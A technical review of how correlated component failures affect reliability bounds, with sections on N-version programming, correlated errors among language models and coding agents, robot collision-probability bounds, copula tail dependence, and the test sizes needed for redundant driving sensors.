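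If components are associated, multiplying their probabilities gives limits on the system's failure rate. A path set is a group of components that keeps the system working if all its members work, and a cut set is a group that brings the system down if all its members fail. The system's success probability is at least the product of the success probabilities along its best path, and its failure probability is at least the product of the failure probabilities in its worst cut. Here, the path of one sensor and the planner limits failures to just under 200 in a million, and the planner alone is a cut, so there are at least 100. The independent figure of 100.01 could therefore be too high by at most 0.01 in a million, but too low by nearly 100. A cautious engineer can multiply success probabilities along the chain if association is plausible, but should count the two sensors as no better than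 one until joint tests show otherwise.

Dependence can also raise or lower the failure probability of a voting system. If three channels each fail with probability $p$ and the system needs two of them, it fails with probability $3p^2-2p^3$ under independence and $p$ if the three always fail together. Total dependence is therefore worse when $p$ is below one half and better when $p$ is above it. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider agents that each pass 61% of the time. The vote fails with probability 0.338 under independence and about 0.37 under one joint distribution that matches their measured association. They point out that the pairwise figures do not determine the answer, because they do not fix the probability that all three fail.

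### Why separately built channels fail together

For redundant channels, whether it is safe to assume independence depends on the covariance between their failures, and theory gives a reason to expect it to be positive. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. The expected benefit relied on the assumption that versions written by different people would fail independently.

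Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed that independent development does not imply independent failure. They start from the fact that a given program either handles a given input correctly or does not, so the randomness comes from which programs and which inputs turn up. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. They call this the intensity of coincident errors, and later work usually calls it the difficulty of the input. If two programmers are a random choice from this population, each one's program fails on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$, and both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

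$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=\big(E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs, except a set with probability zero, are equally difficult. Differences in difficulty are enough to make joint failure more likely than independence predicts, even if the programmers do not communicate, share a textbook or make the same mistake.

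When failures are rare, a small variation in difficulty greatly raises the probability that both detectors miss. Suppose that 99% of demands are so easy that no team's detector misses, and that on the other 1% each team's detector misses with probability 0.01. Each detector then misses with probability 0.0001 overall, as in the redundant example. Both miss with probability $0.01\times0.01^2=0.000001$, which is 100 times the probability under independence.

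The formula gives an average over all pairs of programs the population might produce, so a particular pair can have faults that never coincide. The same approach shows that as the number of versions grows, a majority vote becomes almost certainly right on inputs that fewer than half the programmers would get wrong, and almost certainly wrong on inputs that more than half would get wrong. The failure probability therefore approaches the share of inputs that most programmers would get wrong, and beyond some point adding versions can raise it.

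Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that come from different development methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two such versions would fail together less often than independent ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that even if the covariance is positive, as seems likely, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. For two methods whose difficulties have equal variance, this follows because the covariance cannot exceed that variance. Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to allocate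 methods for certain systems that need only one working version, but they found no simple rule for two-out-of-three voting.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the reasoning to hardware, with operating environments in place of program inputs. In an invented example that shows the effect for sensors, half of all demands come by day and half by night. A camera misses with probability 0.00018 at night and 0.00002 by day, and a laser scanner misses with probability 0.00002 at night and 0.00018 by day. Each misses with probability 0.0001 overall.

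| Pair | Joint misses in 10 billion demands |
|---|---|
| Two cameras | 164 |
| Independent sensors | 100 |
| Camera and laser scanner | 36 |

The third row holds only if nothing else makes the two sensors fail together during the day or at night. An obstacle that is hard for both sensors would quickly cancel the advantage.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between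 programs so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The 27 accepted programs then ran on the same one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed at once, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In a questionnaire, the programmers named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as the difficulty model would predict. The evidence comes from one problem and from students, some of whom had no professional experience. After proponents of N-version programming attacked the paper, Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that its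 subject was one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of version failures. Versions whose failures are dependent can still outvote some errors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts at the original specification, using five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

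The ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because an input that twenty programs fail on counts the same as one that two fail on. Comparing pairs of programs is more informative. There were 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those the two failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 65% of the pairs from the same agent system and 55% of the pairs from different ones, so using different systems helped little. In another 56 pairs the correlation was zero or negative. Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

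Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. They present this as strong evidence for N-version programming with agents, but the gain looks smaller given that one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and without it the average for a single program is about 173. Their figures also imply that if the programs had failed independently, a majority vote would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs, some 400 times less often than it did.

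### Language models that err alike

Studies of question answering suggest that language models from different developers also find the same questions difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the average error correlation stayed at 0.78 when the analysis excluded questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

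*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken majority voting. When models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right on about 95% of questions. A system that must choose among 15 legal answers can't exploit a single correct one the way an obstacle detector can, by braking whenever any channel reports an obstacle and accepting more false alarms.

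However, agreement on the same wrong answer describes what happens once both models are wrong, so it is not the quantity in the sign rule. A redundant design depends first on how often both models are wrong.

### The test with 18,000 missions

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured that directly in 18,000 handoff missions. They fixed the hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis in advance. An agent failed if it broke its contract for a retail or finance task. The first agent always ran the open model Mistral Small. The second agent ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from Google in the remaining 6,000.

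| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Other model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Other model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. It equals 1 if the failures are independent. Changing the model lowered the ratio significantly, but changing the vendor as well had no further significant effect, contrary to one of the registered predictions.

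The last two columns rank the two substitutions differently. The smaller model from the same vendor fails more often, so there are many more missions in which it fails alone, which lowers the shared percentage even if the agents' failures are just as closely linked. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the odds ratio because it is much less sensitive to differences in failure rate, but they chose it after seeing the data. The statistic they had registered does fall significantly between the same-model agents and those from different vendors.

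A handoff can also make the second agent fail because it receives bad input, even if the agents share no weakness. The same pattern appeared in smaller secondary tests, where agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. In one of these tests, two agents always ran the same model, and both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions with any failure, whichever model the third agent ran. A shared model therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the 90% may include some errors that the first agent passed on.

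The experiment has substantial limits. The models were mid-sized, the tasks came from two domains, and all the tests ran on one day. The experiment tried only one substitute from the same vendor and one from another, which is too few to conclude that vendors never matter. The smaller model also differs from Mistral Small in ability, so the design cannot separate the effect of ability from the effect of switching models. The failure rates, 37% to 51%, were far higher than a vehicle's. In a further test, a much stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about two joint failures. Dependence therefore persisted at lower failure rates, but this test was also a handoff.

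Li reached a different conclusion about the cause. In the two-stage pipeline for network traffic, Li compared stages that ran the same model, stages that ran different models, and stages with shuffled pairings, and attributed the remaining dependence to samples that were hard for both stages, not to shared models. The disagreement may arise because Li's stages perform different classification tasks, whereas Bhardwaj's agents work on the same missions to the same kind of contract. Both results fit the difficulty model. Even Bhardwaj's agents from different vendors had an odds ratio above 100, so replacing a model removed only part of the dependence.

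Li proves that positive association between failures makes a chain more reliable than independence predicts and a redundant system less reliable, so assuming independence is safe for the chain but not for the redundant system. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn in general terms that multiplying the reliabilities of components that share a model is unsafe, but their own proposition limits this to redundancy. For the two agents with the same model, independence predicts that the chain fails on 61.9% of missions, but it failed on 40.3%, so multiplying the reliabilities was far too pessimistic. One registered hypothesis also labels the independence bound unsafe when the observed reliability is higher than the product, although the bound errs on the safe side in that case.

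The warning does apply if the second agent's job is to catch the first one's errors. If a reviewer failed on the same missions as the second agent, both the work and the review would be wrong on 36.3% of missions, compared with 14.6% if their failures were independent.

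## How much tightness a dependence model buys

The union bound, which sums the modules' marginal failure probabilities, never underestimates the probability that a chain fails. Assuming independence doesn't underestimate it either when the module failures are positively associated. Some robot-planning researchers say the union bound makes safe plans look impossible, while others say its error is negligible. Whether a chain needs a tighter estimate depends on how many violations a typical failed run contains.

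### The limit for a chain

Let $N$ be the number of modules that fail in a run. The sum of the marginals, $S_1$, is the average of $N$, and the system fails when $N$ is at least 1. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{S_1}{P(\text{at least one fails})}=E[N\mid N\ge1].$$

The sum of the module failure probabilities overstates the system's failure probability by a factor equal to the average number of module failures in a failed run. In the series example, 114 failed runs contain 150 module failures, so the factor is 1.32. A failed run contains at most one failure from each of the $n$ modules, so the factor never exceeds $n$ when the marginals are exact.

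A dependence model can tighten the union bound by a factor of $n$, the number of modules, only if all the modules fail equally often and always together. In general, the factor is at most the sum of the marginals divided by the largest one, which is 1.5 in the series example. If perception failed in 1% of runs and planning and control in 0.01% each, no dependence model could lower the sum by more than 2%.

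Assuming independence gains almost nothing. In the series example it gives

$$1-0.990\times0.996\times0.999=0.014946,$$

which is 0.4% below the sum of 0.015. Under independence the overlaps are products of marginals, and these products add up to at most $S_1^2/2$. By Bonferroni's lower bound, independence therefore lowers the sum by at most a fraction $S_1/2$. That is 0.75% for a sum of 0.015 and 0.00005% for a sum of one in a million.

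A dependence model substantially tightens the bound only when modules fail together with a probability about as large as their individual failure probabilities. Perception and planning fail together with probability 0.003, three quarters of planning's failure probability, and this pair accounts for 0.0030 of the total reduction of 0.0036.

The possible gain grows with the number of modules, but partial dependence limits the growth. Suppose $n$ modules have the same small failure probability, and a share $\beta$ of each module's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, as in the beta factor model. The union bound then exceeds the true failure probability by a factor of about $n/(\beta+n(1-\beta))$.

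| Modules or checks | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=0.95$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.17 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 16.8 | 100 |

The factor stays below $1/(1-\beta)$ for any number of modules. A dependence model can therefore tighten the bound only a little for a pipeline of three modules, but a lot for a hundred checks that nearly always fail together.

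### The range for a redundant system

In the redundant example, the joint failure probability is at most 0.0001 if the engineer assumes nothing about dependence and 0.00000001 if the channels are independent. To claim any figure below 0.0001, the engineer must assume that the second detector catches some of the obstacles the first misses. For a figure of 0.0000001, it must catch 99.9% of them.

Li gives an example of two stages that each fail with probability 0.05 and have an error correlation of 0.298. Compared with independence, this correlation lowers the failure probability of a chain by 15%, from 0.0975 to 0.0833, but raises that of a redundant pair to 6.7 times its value, from 0.0025 to 0.0167. If each stage failed with probability 0.0001 and the correlation stayed the same, the chain's failure probability would still be 15% lower than under independence, but the redundant pair's would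 be about 3,000 times higher.

### What a loose bound costs

When a team divides a fixed failure limit for the whole system among its modules, a loose sum makes each module's limit stricter than necessary, though it does not make the system more dangerous. In Li's example, a three-stage pipeline has a limit of 10%, so each stage may fail in only 3.3% of runs. If the stages always failed together, each could fail in 10% of runs.

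Each check gets a smaller share when a robot checks for collisions repeatedly. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on planning robot movements, notes that with $m$ obstacles and $H$ time steps, Boole's inequality leaves each check $1/(mH)$ of the permitted collision probability. With five obstacles and 40 steps, a 5% limit becomes 0.025% per check. A team that estimates each probability from samples has to divide its allowance for statistical error in the same way.

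A module with a smaller allowance needs a wider safety margin or prediction region, and how much wider depends on the tail of its errors. For normally distributed errors, the limit that errors exceed once in 10,000 runs is only about 20% larger than the limit they exceed once in 1,000. For the heavy-tailed Pareto losses with exponent 2 used earlier, the same tenfold cut in the allowance more than triples the limit, from 31 to 99. Part of the 9% to 68% reduction in region size that Sun and Yu obtained with a copula comes from relaxing such allowances.

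### Two stages of intrusion detection

Li measured the gain in tightness on a two-stage pipeline for network traffic. A language model first sorts a connection into one of five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then picks one of four variants of the attack. Each stage outputs a conformal prediction set and fails if the set omits the correct label. If each stage is allowed a 5% failure probability, the union bound on the pipeline's failure probability is 10%.

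Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probing attacks from another, for a total of 12 configurations. For each configuration, Li randomly split the data into calibration and test sets five times. The test sets contained 3,500 and 1,376 samples. Li compared a direct audit with a modular certificate. The direct audit puts one confidence limit on the whole pipeline's failure rate. The modular certificate is Hunter's bound, computed from confidence limits on the two stages' failure rates and their overlap.

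| Method | Average over 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Union bound from the two allowances | 0.100 |
| Measured limits on each stage, added | 0.106 |
| Modular certificate | 0.099 |
| Direct audit | 0.086 |
| Observed failure rate | 0.073 |

The direct audit was 13.7% tighter than the union bound, and the modular certificate was 0.6% tighter. The certificate allows for sampling error in three quantities, which cancelled almost all of the gain from the overlap. In an earlier round with only 397 and 109 test samples, even the direct audit gave 0.124, which was worse than the union bound. With the larger samples, it gave a bound below 0.100 in seven of the 12 configurations, including all six on the probing data.

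Only part of the 13.7% comes from dependence. Li's failure rates for the separate stages add up to about 0.084 on average, because some stages failed less often than their 5% allowance. That accounts for 0.016 of the gap between 0.100 and the observed 0.073, and overlap between failures accounts for the other 0.011. A direct audit captures both effects without a dependence model.

The average error correlation of 0.298 combines two very different datasets. On denial-of-service attacks, the correlation was close to zero for all six models, with a mean of 0.013, and the sum of the stages' actual failure rates exceeded the pipeline's by about 3%. On probing attacks, the mean correlation was 0.583 and the sum exceeded the pipeline's rate by about 41%. The gain from modelling dependence therefore varies greatly by task, and a team cannot assume that a correlation measured on one task holds for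 another.

Li motivates the experiment by arguing that splitting the limit makes prediction sets so large that the system must pass many more cases to human analysts, but did not measure how often this would happen. Fewer than 0.1% of the sets contained two or more labels. The rest contained one label or none, and a smaller allowance would probably have turned some of the empty sets into correct single labels.

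### Dependence created by the labels

Li's first design, in which the second stage's label merely renamed the first's, had suggested a much larger gain, 37% instead of 14%. A theorem in the preprint shows why such designs mislead. Suppose that every fine label belongs to one coarse category, and that whenever a fine label is in the second stage's set, its category is in the first stage's set. If the first stage's set omits the correct category, the second stage's set must omit the correct fine label, so every coarse failure is also a fine failure. The overlap then equals the coarse stage's failure probability $p_c$, and the correlation is

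$$\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_f)}{p_f(1-p_c)}},$$

where $p_f$ is the fine stage's failure probability. With failure probabilities of 2% and 5%, the correlation is 0.62, whatever the models have learned. If the two probabilities are equal, it is 1.

Subtracting this overlap tightens the bound because one decision is described as two stages. A team that merged the stages would get the same bound without measuring any dependence.

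### Collision limits in robot planning

Modeling dependence tightens the bound much more in robot planning, because collisions at different time steps overlap far more than module failures do. Planners often work under a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the robot collides at any point on its path. A common method bounds this probability by adding up the collision probabilities at each waypoint. A robot that has drifted into an obstacle's space at one waypoint is usually still there at the next, so the sum counts the same collision many times.

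Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) measured the effect in simulation in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They planned paths for a robot with a feedback controller and random disturbances, and adjusted each path until about 1% of simulated runs collided. The estimates below are for a robot moving in two dimensions along about 100 waypoints.

| Estimate | Collision probability |
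|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1.01% |
| Sum over waypoints | 22.67% |
| Waypoints assumed independent | 20.35% |
| Each waypoint conditioned on no earlier collision | 2.04% |

Assuming independence again gives a result close to the sum. The union bound accounts for only part of the factor of 22, because these methods also approximate the collision probability at each waypoint. The conditional method, an approximate version of the chain rule, comes much closer to the simulated probability but has no guarantee. For a three-dimensional robot with momentum, it gave 0.59%, compared with 0.66% in simulation.

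Adding waypoints makes the union bound looser. If the disturbances can push the robot anywhere, every point on a path has a collision probability of at least some $\varepsilon>0$, so the sum over $k$ waypoints is at least $k\varepsilon$ and grows without limit. The independence estimate approaches 1 as $k$ grows. With fewer waypoints, the sum no longer bounds the collision probability of the whole path, because the robot can hit an obstacle between them.

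In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) tested whether accounting for pairwise overlaps tightens the upper bound on risk. They planned 100 paths through random obstacles and compared several upper bounds with estimates from 100,000 simulated runs of each path.

| Upper bound | Average error (percentage points) | Seconds per path |
|---|---|---|
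| Sum over time steps | 40.59 | 0.01 |
| Totals $S_1$ and $S_2$ only | 38.15 | 2.43 |
| Hunter's bound, best tree | 8.63 | 2.41 |
| Hunter's bound, successive steps only | 10.25 | 0.18 |

The simulations took 47 seconds per path. The errors of the upper and lower bounds together imply that these paths had an average collision probability between 55% and 59%. The sum was therefore close to 100% on average and almost uninformative.

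Linking each time step only to the one before it works nearly as well as the best tree. Each link subtracts the probability of being in collision at both steps, so the bound adds up the probabilities of entering collision instead of the probabilities of being in it. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) uses the same idea to estimate collision probability in continuous time. Patil and Tanaka found that their bound also loosens as the steps get shorter, but much more slowly than the sum of the per-step probabilities.

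*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) defends the sum by calculating that a 1% limit corresponds to a true failure probability of about 0.99%, so the loss is negligible for the small limits that users prefer. The calculation assumes that a collision at one time step does not usually imply collisions at others. That may hold for widely spaced steps, or for separate obstacles that the robot cannot hit at the same time, but it fails for the closely spaced waypoints in Janson and colleagues' test.

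Even a very loose bound may worsen the resulting plan only slightly. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) compares a planner based on Boole's inequality with the paper's own planner, which limits the expected shortfall over the whole flight using 50 sampled scenarios. Both planned flights for a simulated drone with an uncertain load among three uncertain obstacles.

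| Permitted collisions | Actual, Boole | Actual, sampling | Control effort, Boole | Control effort, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 69.9 | 76.6 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 61.8 | 54.0 |
| 20% | 3.9% | 8.4% | 54.5 | 48.3 |
| 30% | 6.0% | 11.7% | 50.7 | 46.0 |

The planner based on Boole's inequality used only a fifth to a quarter of the permitted risk, even though it could divide that risk optimally among the checks. Some of this slack comes from its Gaussian approximation of the drone's position. The planner needed 10% to 14% more control effort than the sampling planner at the three looser risk limits, but at the 5% limit it needed less effort and collided less often.

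The path can become much longer when the extra clearance closes a gap between obstacles, because the robot must then take a different route. The planner may also report that no safe path exists when there is one. In other cases, Janson and colleagues expect the sum to add little path length, because with Gaussian disturbances a small shift away from an obstacle greatly reduces the collision probability.

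## Estimating joint failures from scarce data

A dependence model improves a guarantee only if a team can collect enough data to estimate the dependence. This is often feasible for a chain of modules, because the joint failures that tighten the union bound are nearly as common as individual failures. In the series example, perception and planning fail together in 3 of every 1,000 runs. Estimating dependence is harder in a redundant system, because its designers add channels to make joint failures rare.

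Fitting a copula to ordinary runs does not require waiting for joint failures, but few of those runs contain the large errors that determine the estimated joint failure probability.

### How often extremes coincide

Let $U$ and $V$ be the ranks of two detectors' errors, and suppose that each detector misses an obstacle when its rank exceeds $1-p$. The tail-dependence coefficient is

$$\lambda=\lim_{p\to0}P(V>1-p\mid U>1-p).$$

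The tail dependence coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of the first detector's misses that the second repeats, in the limit as misses become rare. If $\lambda$ is positive and each detector misses with small probability $p$, both miss with probability of about $\lambda p$, so adding the second detector reduces misses only by a fixed factor of about $1/\lambda$.

For the Gumbel copula $\lambda=2-2^{1/\theta}$, which is 0.59 for $\theta=2$. For the Gaussian copula it is zero whatever the correlation, as long as the correlation is below 1. For the Student-t copula it is

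$$\lambda=2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $t_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of Student's t with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With $\nu=4$ and $\rho=0.5$ this gives 0.253. Even with $\rho=0$ it gives 0.076.

A coefficient of zero doesn't imply independence, and it covers cases that differ greatly in practice. In 1996 Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn proposed a finer measure for them, the number $\eta$ in

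$$P(U>1-p,\;V>1-p)=L(1/p)\,p^{1/\eta},$$

where $L$ is a factor that changes very slowly as $p$ shrinks. Independence gives $\eta=0.5$ and tail dependence gives $\eta=1$. The Gaussian copula has $\eta=(1+\rho)/2$, or 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5. Making each detector ten times more reliable then makes joint misses about 22 times rarer, compared with 100 times under independence and 10 times under tail dependence.

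### Gaussian against Student-t

Suppose that, for the redundant example, one engineer fits a Gaussian copula and another a Student-t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, and that both find a correlation of 0.5. Let $z=3.719$ and $s=13.034$ be the limits that a standard normal variable and a t variable with 4 degrees of freedom exceed with probability 0.0001. The joint miss probabilities are

$$P_{\text{Gaussian}}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\arcsin\rho}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z^2}{1+\sin\phi}\Big)d\phi\approx0.0000023,$$

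$$P_{\text{Student-t}}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\arcsin\rho}\Big(1+\frac{2s^2}{\nu(1+\sin\phi)}\Big)^{-\nu/2}d\phi\approx0.0000256.$$

As $\nu$ grows, the second formula approaches the first. Here the Student-t result is 11 times the Gaussian one. Applying the same formulas to less reliable detectors shows where the two models' results diverge.

| Each detector misses | Second repeats the first's miss, Gaussian | Second repeats the first's miss, Student-t |
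|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 26% |

In 1,000 recorded demands, both detectors would have an error in their own worst 10% about 32 times under the Gaussian copula and 38 times under the Student-t. Both would have an error in their own worst 1% about 1.3 times under the Gaussian and 2.9 times under the Student-t. Random variation easily hides differences of this size.

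A likelihood comparison that uses all the ranks is more sensitive, and a few hundred demands would usually be enough to choose between these two copulas. But the result depends mostly on ordinary errors, and the true copula may be neither of the two. Under the Student-t copula, both errors are among the worst 1% on about 3 in every 1,000 demands. Changing only how the errors pair up within that small group can put the joint miss probability anywhere from 0 to about 0.00007, and a thousand demands would include far too few of these cases to show the pairing.

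### The runs needed to see one joint failure

If two modules fail together with probability $q$, then $n$ independent runs contain at least one joint failure with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For this to reach 95%, $n$ must be about $3/q$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. If $q$ is one in a million, that is about three million runs. The redundant example needs 117,000 runs if the Student-t copula is right, 1.3 million if the Gaussian is right, and 300 million if the detectors fail independently.

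Li proves that any statistical method needs on the order of $1/q$ runs to reliably detect an overlap of $q$. The exact binomial lower limit on an overlap is above zero only if the test contains at least one joint failure. Another method could report a positive overlap without seeing a joint failure, but at 95% confidence it may do so at most 5% of the time, because a true overlap of zero always produces a test with no joint failures. With far fewer than $1/q$ runs, a true overlap of $q$ nearly always produces the same result, so the method will rarely detect it. The proof shows that any method needs at least about $2.3/q$ runs to detect the overlap 95% of the time at 95% confidence, compared with $3/q$ for the exact limit.

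The theorem applies to methods that use only pass-or-fail records of joint failures. Methods that use severity scores can get below the limit, but only by adding an assumption that links small errors to failures.

Detecting an overlap between failures also takes fewer runs than using it to prove that the system meets a target. Li shows that the number of runs needed to prove that a system's failure probability is below a target grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the gap between the two. In the series example, 1,000 runs are enough to detect that perception and planning fail together, but it takes about 11,000 to show by direct counting that the system fails in fewer than 1.5% of runs when its true failure rate is 1.14%.

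For a redundant system, the team needs an upper limit on the overlap, which also takes a lot of data. A test of $n$ demands without a joint miss supports a limit of about $3/n$, so a claim of one in a million needs three million demands. Testing each detector alone to one in 10,000 needs only 30,000. Splitting the joint probability with the chain rule doesn't reduce the number of demands. The team would have to show that the second detector misses at most 1% of the demands that the first one misses. That takes 300 misses by the first detector, and at one miss per 10,000 demands, collecting them takes three million demands. The test is also easy to fail, because a system whose true joint miss probability is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million demands without a joint miss.

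### Test plans for redundant sensors

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and other engineers at Audi and the Technical University of Munich calculate how much test driving sensors need to meet a target of one safety-relevant perception error in 10 million hours. Testing a single sensor to that target takes at least 19.2 million hours without an error. They also model three identical sensors whose majority vote must meet the target, and calculate how long each sensor needs testing when every pair has the same error correlation.

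| Error correlation between sensors | Error-free test hours per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
| 0.5 | about 16 million |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The figures for correlations of 0.01 and 0.5 come from applying the paper's beta-binomial model, in which all the sensors share a randomly varying error probability. Redundancy can reduce an infeasible amount of testing to a week's work, but at a correlation of 0.5, five sixths of the original testing is still needed.

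The 40-hour plan also depends on a correlation between sensors that is too small to measure. It allows each sensor to err in about 7 of every 10 million measurement cycles, and if the correlation exceeds that rate, dependence causes more failed votes than chance does. In the reverse calculation, a vote among three sensors that each just meet the target fails 7.1 million times more often at a correlation of 0.00001 than at zero. Berk and colleagues conclude that the problem becomes demonstrating a low correlation, which they expect to need a larger test, though they do not say how large.

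Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic use German road deaths in 2019 to estimate how many labelled camera frames it would take to prove that a perception system causes fatal accidents much less often than human drivers do. They treat each channel as a complete detector, so the system fails only if all channels do. Their best-case and worst-case estimates differ in assumptions such as how much safer than a human the system must be.

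| System under test | Frames, best case | Frames, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | 1.95 billion |

Labelling the frames for the direct test would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. With two independent channels, the test would be feasible in the best case, but not if the channels had a correlation of 0.01.

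They then work out how many tests it takes to show that the correlation is low enough to use the smaller test. The correlation must be no larger than the channel's own failure probability. Showing this for two channels takes roughly $z^2/p_{\text{tol}}$ tests, where $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerated failure probability of the whole system and $z^2$ is between about 3 and 14, depending on the confidence required. The direct test takes $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ to $9/p_{\text{tol}}$ tests, so the smaller test saves nothing overall. This agrees with the $3/q$ rule, since independent channels that just meet the target fail together with probability $p_{\text{tol}}$.

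The sample-size formula relies on a normal approximation and misleads if a team uses it for a looser claim. For a claim that the correlation is below 0.01, it gives a sample size of only about 27,000 tests. A channel that fails once in 70,000 tests would probably not fail in 27,000, and the correlation cannot be calculated without failures.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in the German conference paper *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, are more hopeful. With a stricter target of one error in a billion hours, three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, each sensor needs about 1,000 hours of testing, whereas a direct test would take two billion. They argue on engineering grounds, without measurements, that radar, camera and lidar should be only weakly dependent because they measure different physical effects, and that this would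 still greatly reduce the testing needed. They list the dependence between sensor technologies among the unsolved problems, and note that the beta-binomial model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence. Under that model, a correlation of 0.01, which is weak by most standards, required about 14,000 times as much testing as independence in the 2017 example.

### Fleet data without a reference truth

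Customer cars could supply the millions of hours of driving, but nobody records what was really on the road. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (2021) describes how time-consuming it is to establish this reference in field tests. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019), Berk, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the reference is needed. The 2018 paper summarises the method.

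1. Choose an area near the car and record, at each moment, which sensors report an object there. Three sensors have eight possible patterns of reports.
2. Treat the presence of an object as an unknown variable, and write the probability of each pattern in terms of the sensors' detection rates, their false-alarm rates, the frequency of objects and the dependence between sensor errors.
3. Use Bayesian inference to find the rates that fit the observed frequencies of the patterns.

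The method thus uses agreement between the sensors in place of ground truth. Berk and colleagues state that it learns the correct rates as long as its dependence model is adequate. Data from three sensors are not enough to check this condition. The eight frequencies add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers, and a model with independent errors already has seven unknowns (three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the frequency of objects).

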